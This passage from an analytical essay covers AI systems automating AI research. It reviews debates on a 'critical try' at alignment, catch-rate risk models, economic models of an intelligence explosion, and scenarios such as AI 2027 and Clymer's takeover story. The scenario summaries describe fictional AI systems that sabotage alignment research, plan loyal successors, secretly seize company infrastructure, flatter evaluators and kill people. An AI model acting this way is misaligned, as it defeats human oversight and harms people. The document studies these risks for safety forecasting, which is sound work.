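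Both sides therefore accept that people must come to trust some AI system without another trustworthy AI to check it. They disagree about whether this will happen before AI systems can prevent people from correcting them. If people can still check and correct that first system, getting it right may be difficult, but it isn't a critical try. If any system capable enough to help is already capable enough to prevent correction, there is no safe way to start using AI systems to check their successors.

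Vaniver had two further objections. First, the problems at different levels of capability may differ in kind, so that solving one does little to help solve the next. Learning not to invent facts, for example, doesn't teach a system how to stop another system from flattering its users. Computer security is a discouraging precedent, because programmers have patched holes for decades while new features keep creating others. Second, even if each step usually works, the risk of failure accumulates. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has only about an 82% chance of surviving ten.

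### Whether there is time for the work

The chain also needs time. Commenters discussed this in September 2025 on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), which defends the book's central claim that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Greenblatt doubted that "current techniques" was a fair description of a world in which a million AI systems somewhat smarter than people had each spent 100 years on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AI systems without a substantial pause or slowdown first.

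Greenblatt responded with what he called pretty crude modelling. He assumed that a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of AI takeover and never slows down, and that its first systems fit to take over all safety work are aligned. He guessed that these systems would succeed if more than 100,000 of them could do the equivalent of 20 consecutive years of work before AI became much more capable (by three standard deviations). At 40 times human speed, that work would take six months. He thought there was a 65% chance that capabilities would advance that far within six months, which would be too soon. But the systems doing the safety work would also improve along the way, and might finish in under three weeks. With that included, he put the chance of success at about 80%.

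That figure leaves out the risk that the first systems aren't aligned or aren't good enough for the job. Greenblatt put this risk at roughly 70% if companies used their safety effort as he expected, and 25% if they used it ideally, though he later said one of the numbers behind the 70% was too pessimistic. Combining his original figures gives about a one in four chance of getting through both stages with the effort he expected, and three in five with ideal effort. He thought the real prospects were somewhat better, because companies might slow down or find another route.

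Habryka noticed that Greenblatt was now assuming only a fiftieth of the labour he had first mentioned. Greenblatt said the difference was within his margin of error for how much work alignment needs. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether a company could safely go ahead at full speed, but it does suggest that a company could improve its chances a good deal before the first link by using its safety effort better.

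Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the pessimism about the first stage. He argued that capabilities research would by then also require good judgement about matters that are hard to check, so a company whose AI systems could provide that judgement for capabilities research should be able to get it for alignment research too, as long as the systems weren't scheming. Greenblatt thought that capabilities research would still get better feedback, but Shah wasn't persuaded.

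### Too weak, or plausibly wrong

Even if one generation of AI is the only chance to get alignment right, it might not be the first generation able to automate research. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* suggests that these first systems will be too weak to pose serious risks. They might try to deceive the people evaluating their work, but the evaluators would catch them fairly easily and conclude that the systems were useless. If the problem proved hard to fix, automated research would arrive later and society would have longer to prepare.

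This is plausible for a system that deceives people clumsily and often. It is less plausible for one that does excellent work on capabilities and misbehaves only occasionally, because a company would have strong reasons to keep using it. The system also wouldn't need to be able to overpower anyone if it could shape its successor's aims without being noticed. The same essay acknowledges that aligning an AI system at one level might require help from a system at the next level up, in which case people would have to rely on each system before they knew how to make it safe.

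John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, claimed in a 2025 post that catastrophe will mostly come from later and stronger AI, after early systems have produced alignment research that looks right but isn't. Abram Demski, who quotes the claim in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds it plausible. In this scenario, a company asks its automated researchers how to align superintelligence. Even if they aren't scheming against anyone, they give a convincing answer that is wrong, and nobody can test it on a real superintelligence without risking disaster. The company adopts the answer, carries on, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

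A commenter objected that if a system's safety ideas are plausible rubbish, its self-improvement ideas should be too, so it shouldn't lead to superintelligence. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term, and discard it if it doesn't. Its long-term effects are much harder to check. AI systems will therefore tend to learn what produces good results soon, and the changes that cause trouble later will be among those that seemed to work.

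Demski's worry came partly from early 2025 models that had given him convincing but invalid proofs. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since then, and computers can now check many of their proofs. But no program can check whether a training method will still work on a system nobody has built. The commenter also thought it hardly mattered whether early systems failed by producing bad research, by scheming, or by admitting that they didn't know. Demski thought that admitting ignorance was different, because it gives a company a reason to stop. If he is right, the first automated researchers could be pivotal without being dangerous themselves, and developers should want them to admit what they don't know as well as to be free of hostile aims.

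### How much the catch rate matters

Vaniver's remark about losses at each step can be turned into a simple model. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that developers catch and repair 90% of these flaws. The chance that a flaw gets through in any one generation is 20% of 10%, or 2%, which happens to match the 98% survival rate in Vaniver's example. Over *n* generations, the chance that at least one gets through is

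1 − (1 − *f* × *m*)^*n*

where *f* is the chance that a generation is flawed and *m* is the share of flaws that developers miss. For ten generations this comes to about 18%. If developers catch only half of the flaws, it is about 65%.

| Share of flaws caught | 1 generation | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
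| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Suppose that developers make one generation perfect and leave the other nine unchanged. With a 50% catch rate, the ten-generation risk falls from 65% to 61%, whichever generation they choose. Raising the catch rate to 90% across all ten instead lowers the risk to 18%. In this model, the catch rate therefore matters much more than which generation developers call critical.

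This result depends partly on the model's assumption that the generations are independent, which people who call the first automated researchers pivotal deny. If a perfect first generation also improved the checks on its successors, so that developers caught 90% of later flaws instead of 50%, the total risk would be about 17%. Even then, nearly all of the benefit would come from the higher catch rate, and the first generation would matter mainly because it helped build the checks.

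In this model, many small steps are not necessarily safer than a few large ones. Twenty steps with a 10% chance of a flaw carry about the same risk of an uncaught flaw as ten steps with a 20% chance, if the catch rate stays at 90%. Smaller steps help only if they reduce the chance of a flaw in each step by a larger factor than they increase the number of steps, or if they make flaws easier to catch.

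A constant catch rate is probably the least realistic assumption. If the rate started at 95% and fell by five percentage points each generation, reaching 50% in the tenth, the total risk would be about 43%, mostly from the last five generations. AI help with oversight could instead make the rate rise. Developers may also miss the same kinds of flaws every time. If there were a 10% chance that their methods missed every serious flaw, and otherwise they caught them all, the ten-generation risk would be about 9%, half the original figure. However, repeating the same checks on later generations would not reduce that risk.

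Counting a flaw as caught also assumes that developers can repair it, but retraining a system might only teach it to hide the flaw better. On the other hand, a missed flaw isn't always fatal, because developers may find it in a later generation while they can still correct it. The failure Wentworth describes doesn't fit the model at all. Every early generation could be free of hostile aims and pass every check, and still develop an alignment method that is wrong for the next system.

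## Economic models of AI speeding up AI research

If AI systems take over most AI research, how much faster their successors arrive will depend on two effects. The first is the immediate speedup when a great deal of AI labour becomes available. The second is the feedback that follows, as each improvement in AI adds to the labour working on the next one. Economists already had models of both effects for ordinary research, and since about 2023 they and AI forecasters have been fitting these models to AI companies.

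### Labour and experiments

A production function is a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of input. In most models of AI research the inputs are cognitive labour, *L*, whether people or AI systems supply it, and computing power for experiments, *K*. The simplest formula is called Cobb-Douglas:

*R* = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

*R* is research effort, the amount of useful research done in a given time, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of compute. If compute and labour matter equally, *a* is one half, and ten times as much labour with the same compute gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much research effort. If the rate of software progress is proportional to research effort, software also progresses about 3.2 times as fast.

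The assumption here is that an extra 1% of labour always adds the same percentage to output, however scarce compute has become. A company with a million AI researchers and a single chip could still speed up by adding researchers. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), drops that assumption:

*R* = [*a* × *K*^*p* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*p*]^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

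The elasticity, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists call inputs substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares substitutes to butter and margarine, and complements to left and right shoes, which are useless apart. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The formula still assumes the same elasticity at every scale, from a company of a few thousand people to one with millions of AI researchers.

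With equal shares and an elasticity of one half, ten times the labour makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double its speed.

| Labour uplift | Complements (*σ* = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (*σ* = 1) | Substitutes (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

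When labour only doubles, the three versions give nearly the same results. Records from years when AI helped researchers a little therefore provide almost no evidence about which version will hold once it helps them a great deal.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

In Davidson's example of AI workers writing papers, progress accelerates as long as each doubling of AI efficiency takes less than twice the work of the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition using *r*, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They count as a doubling any improvement that adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. Progress accelerates even with no new hardware if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns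 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for these two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within three months, so *r* would have to fall at some point as software approached physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

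With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. This improvement would require no new chips and would come when AI could already do the research.

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from earlier work by Epoch AI.

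| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current frontier AI. The figure for algorithms in general is the crudest, as it comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates twice by judgement. They first raised them to about 1 to 4, to allow for better post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then halved that range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data came from years when researchers' compute was growing. They put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware,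 if people did nothing to prevent it, at 30% to 60%. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

Estimates of *r* depend heavily on the adjustment for fixed hardware, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a larger adjustment. They estimated that OpenAI's compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while its software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Weighting compute at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives an *r* just under 1. Their estimates based on counts of published papers were higher. But if AI labour grows and compute doesn't, then under Cobb-Douglas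 the only growing input is labour, which has a weight of one third, so *r* must be divided by three. All their estimates then fall below 1.

Ho and Whitfill don't much trust the estimates they started with either. Counts of papers on language leave out ideas borrowed from computer vision, and figures from one company leave out what it learned from universities. The standard model also sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in the model a huge workforce could finish its research almost immediately. They point out that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

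### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour directly. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more compute per employee. If compute and labour are good substitutes, that ratio should change by a larger percentage than the relative price. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute quite easily.

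They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the frontier model, and frontier models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. On this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

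Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. Their second calculation also controls for training compute, so prices can explain only differences in headcount, which makes the near-zero result less surprising than it looks. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

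Whitfill and Wu proved that if the elasticity in the model is below 1, compute caps research effort, and automation produces an explosion only if discoveries make later discoveries easier so fast that human researchers alone could have caused one. They find that condition implausible.

AI researchers tend to take the compute objection seriously. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine abundant AI labour, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. More efficient algorithms would not necessarily clear the backlog. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make it worthwhile to train a more capable frontier model. If experiments must scale with the frontier model to be useful, a company can run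 no more of them than before.

Eth and Davidson reply that experiments may not have to grow with the largest models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also concentrate on prompting and on the software around a model, which need few large experiments. Past growth is also some evidence against a compute bottleneck, because the CES formula treats labour and compute symmetrically. If labour and raw compute were strong complements, companies whose compute grew much faster than their staff should have run short of people and stopped gaining from new chips, and they evidently haven't. This argument doesn't apply to the version of the model that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because the number of those experiments may hardly have grown.

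The time training takes is a separate problem, since even perfect ideas don't produce a new model until someone trains it. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But gains used for speed couldn't also improve capability, so *r* would have to start comfortably above 1.

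### A threshold from 2026

In July 2026 Whitfill returned to the subject with Tom Cunningham, also of METR, and seven other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They avoid having to choose a production function. They ask how much a more capable model adds to total research effort, which a company could in principle measure, and they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more people or chips.

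In their calculation, progress accelerates if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which is about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for each doubling of efficiency;
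- the gain in research effort from each extra point, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

The missing number, how much each additional point raises research productivity, would have to be at least 15%. At about that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would just double research effort, so the next doubling would take no longer even though it is harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research at least 15% more productive.

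For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points gained since February 2025. This comes to 9% per point, too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, and an average over 16 points could fail to show a recent jump.

This conclusion is easy to reverse. One estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But the fourfold gain is in people's work, not all research inputs. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal shares, it would only double research effort, and the gain would drop to about 4% a point, below either threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham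 call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

There is too little data to make forecasts with this model, but it shows which number the forecast depends on and how to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much they achieve. As an easier substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

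They also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. They describe an experiment that fits this pattern, though it was only one run on one task. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at around $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

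Human labour can be a similar obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, but the extra labour helps less and less until AI becomes capable enough to take over the remaining human tasks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

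Gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help only on ever larger training runs, progress will stall when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have had little reason to look for algorithms suited to fixed compute while compute was growing so fast, and might find some if they tried. Compute probably won't be fixed anyway, since more capable models earn money that buys more chips, although that feedback loop is slower.

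### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The models can also be run backwards to infer the labour uplift that must have caused observed progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) does this, starting from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

Cotra's first step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If software had supplied half of the growth and the total growth rate doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress must have become three times as fast. If software had supplied two thirds, it must have become 2.5 times as fast. She estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3,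 but widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step uses a Cobb-Douglas production function in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important. With compute held fixed, labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find and that the human workforce is growing no faster than before. After several months at double speed, researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace takes more labour than it did at the start. This brings her estimate of the uplift to perhaps ten times, which she calls very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

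Cotra means that it is as if researchers lived through ten working days for every day that passed outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

This result depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If labour and compute had equal shares and an elasticity of substitution of one half, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so it could not have made progress 2.5 times as fast. If METR's measurement is right and AI labour caused the speed-up, complementarity that strong is ruled out. But faster growth in experiment compute might have caused part of the speed-up, in which case the labour uplift would be smaller.

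Kwa had made a similar calculation in July and got a much lower number. Using Greenblatt's suggested exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, he found that an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development. The exponents explain little of the difference. Kwa doesn't separate software progress from growth in training compute or adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

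He also estimated the uplift from code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and nothing else had sped up, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2. It could still be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's figure is for the spring of 2026 and Cotra's is for the autumn, so both could be roughly right if the uplift rises very steeply in between.

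Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both *r* and the 15% threshold were meant as tests of whether it compounds. A one-time jump in labour can double the pace for a while even when *r* is below 1, so a doubled pace isn't enough to show that the acceleration compounds.

### Contact with the outside world

All these models treat AI research as something a company can do with its own staff and chips. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that AI can get very far that way. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, he says that the outside world limits the pace. An AI system that books travel has to learn from its failures on the odd cases that come up in real bookings. Those cases take time to accumulate, and few customers want the system to learn on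 their trips. Narayanan adds that mistakes in the real world are expensive, which he thinks helps explain why AI tools for writing research reports became useful before AI shoppers did. More chips would not make the odd cases accumulate faster or the mistakes less expensive.

Cotra replied that skills might transfer. A system trained on games, code, simulations and work inside the company that built it might become so good at learning that it needed very little practice at anything else. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his view, as would an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if it were far too slow and expensive to sell. He had seen no sign that more compute alone would make agents that reliable.

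His objection is probably weakest for AI research. Its raw materials are code and data, a failed experiment usually uses up only computing time, and the errors don't affect customers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate on their own. This might produce a system that is very good at raising benchmark scores but still slow to learn an unfamiliar job, unless it discovers a better way of learning.

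Cotra is most worried about a world in which companies use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that people outside notice little until the change reaches them suddenly. Narayanan predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies. Cotra asked whether he would still think so if he could see inside those companies and found AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said that would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

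## Scenarios of 2024 and 2025 built around automated AI researchers

Economic models estimate how fast AI research might go, but they leave out whether anyone notices that a system is misaligned, who can stop it, and how rivals react. Scenarios cover these questions. Three well-known ones from 2024 and 2025 are built around the kind of company that worries Cotra, one that uses AI mainly to build better AI.

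Writing a coherent story with dates and numbers exposes assumptions that a general argument can leave vague. But each added detail makes the story less likely. If a story needs ten developments, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the most detailed of the three scenarios, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

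### Trendlines and a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is closer to an extended forecast than a story. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described it as useful but reliant on a lot of speculation.

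In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from the growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which had been increasing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year, and by 10,000 in four years. He adds gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. By his account, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, so another jump of that size would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The compute trends can be measured, but the comparison with schoolchildren is much looser, because GPT-4 knew far more than any high-schooler and was far worse at long projects.

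Hundreds of millions of AGIs then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. This is a speed-up of at least tenfold, as in Davidson's talk the previous year. The work begins inside a leading American company, but Aschenbrenner expects the US government to get involved through some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that it could easily go wrong in a rapid intelligence explosion. The decisive choice in his account is whether the United States secures its AI secrets and keeps enough of a lead over China to manage the danger.

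Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, tells a darker story about a single company in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025). It begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. The company uses loops of self-improvement to train a far more capable successor, U3, which quickly automates the company's research and development. Staff worry that they can't understand U3's internal reasoning, but the company's leaders, under pressure from competing companies and countries, largely ignore them. U3 keeps cooperating in public while it develops aims of its own, and after it becomes superintelligent it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure. By then nobody can decide anything, so the choice that mattered was the earlier one to continue despite the warnings.

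### The agents of *AI 2027*

The third scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), gives the most numbers. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had also worked at OpenAI. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

OpenBrain trains each model mainly to speed up its own research, and the scenario gives a "progress multiplier" for each stage. A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in compute, which supplies about half of AI progress in the scenario. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

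| Date in the story | System | Progress multiplier | What people at OpenBrain do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Use it like a scatterbrained but quick employee |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each manage a team of AI systems |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Choose experiments, but no longer need to code |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Mostly try to keep up, though the best still help with ideas |
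| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 | Contribute less each week |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Can barely follow the work |

These multipliers are much smaller than the growth in labour behind them. In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast because coding was only part of the work. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. That equals 15 million researchers at human speed, or 5,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 employees OpenBrain has early in the story. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights labour and compute equally, 5,000 times the labour would make research about 70 times as fast, so a research multiplier of 50 is reasonable. But if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were one half, the pace could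 at most double, and most of the story after January 2027 couldn't happen.

Kokotajlo and colleagues partly allow for this. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, multipliers above about 25 require AI systems with considerably better research judgement than any person, because scarce compute makes it so important to choose the right experiments. They also call these numbers highly uncertain and think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

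### Losing the ability to check

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private at first, partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company wants to use it for research. A few dozen US officials know what it can do. China steals its weights in February 2027, so from then on OpenBrain has a rival close behind, and anyone who proposes slowing down has to take that rival into account.

Human review weakens in stages. By April, checking one day of Agent-3's work takes people several days, so they use Agent-2 to help monitor it. Agent-3 also reasons partly in "neuralese", internal vectors that carry much more information than written words but can't be read by people. It tells the truth where training can verify its answers, but elsewhere it tends to say what makes a good impression. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as misaligned but not scheming. It genuinely tries to align Agent-4 and fails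 for much the same reasons as the human staff, who can't reliably tell whether alignment has worked and won't give up much performance for safety.

Agent-4 sabotages the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but such probes often give false alarms, so the evidence is alarming but inconclusive.

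Someone leaks the safety team's memo in October 2027, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese company is two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by giving them excellent advice. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last realistic chance to keep control, although life seems to be getting better. Agent-5 later makes a deal with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

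In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way, so two votes decide whether humanity survives. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, find that the copies' lies contradict one another, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70 by that time. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is thinking. They use it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned, and by April 2028 that line has produced a superintelligence. People survive, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this as a plan.

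The two endings place the critical try at different points. In the race ending, it is the attempt to align Agent-4, because people can't correct what follows. In the slowdown ending, people catch Agent-4 in time, and the safety team believes it has only one shot with Safer-4, the superintelligence. By then AI systems have written most of the safety case. Neither ending places the critical try at Agent-3, although Agent-3 is doing most of the research by June. Agent-3 matters mainly because it fails to align Agent-4 and then helps expose it. This fits better with the claim that the first automated researchers offer the most leverage than with the claim that they are the last chance.

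The slowdown ending also shows how important it is that people can read an AI system's reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first systems to automate AI research still thought mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This point could help a company decide whether to adopt a more efficient design whose reasoning people can't read, even if every date in the scenario were wrong.

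### Why the stories resemble one another

| | Aschenbrenner | Clymer | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI automates research | About 2027 | Within two years of early 2025 | Coding in March 2027, all research by about August |
| Speed-up | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Fast enough for superintelligence within the two years | From 1.5 to 50 times in under two years |
| Where the system runs | A leading company, later with a government project | Inside one company | Inside OpenBrain, under growing government oversight |
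| Human oversight | Unsolved, and at risk in a rush | Fails, because leaders ignore warnings | Falls behind, but catches Agent-4 |
| Deciding choice | Whether America secures its lead and uses it carefully | Whether to continue despite the warnings | The committee's vote |

All three stories have a leader with rivals close behind, a powerful system that most people can't use, and a short period in which a few people make the decisive choice. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the stories came out within ten months of one another, two of the lead authors had worked at OpenAI, and all three writers were extrapolating from the same rapid progress. They could all share a mistaken assumption, such as that labour can largely make up for scarce compute.

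This plot also suits the narrative form. A committee vote makes a good climax, while the failure that Wentworth describes, in which honest AI systems produce alignment research that looks right but isn't, has no villain and perhaps no moment when anyone realises what is at stake. None of the three scenarios explores what happens if a shortage of experiments holds the speed-up to two or three times for years. The economic evidence doesn't rule this out, though it would make a duller story. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, so its version of events may come to mind much more readily than less vividly described alternatives.

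When the scenario came out, Alexander, the blogger who rewrote it in a more engaging style, warned readers that its timeline was faster than most of the team expected. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he says that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had later dates. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than as the team's central prediction.

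The same team has since changed parts of the plot. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, because by then several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under that plan. The team evidently thinks there are other possible outcomes besides its first two endings.

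### The record to late 2026

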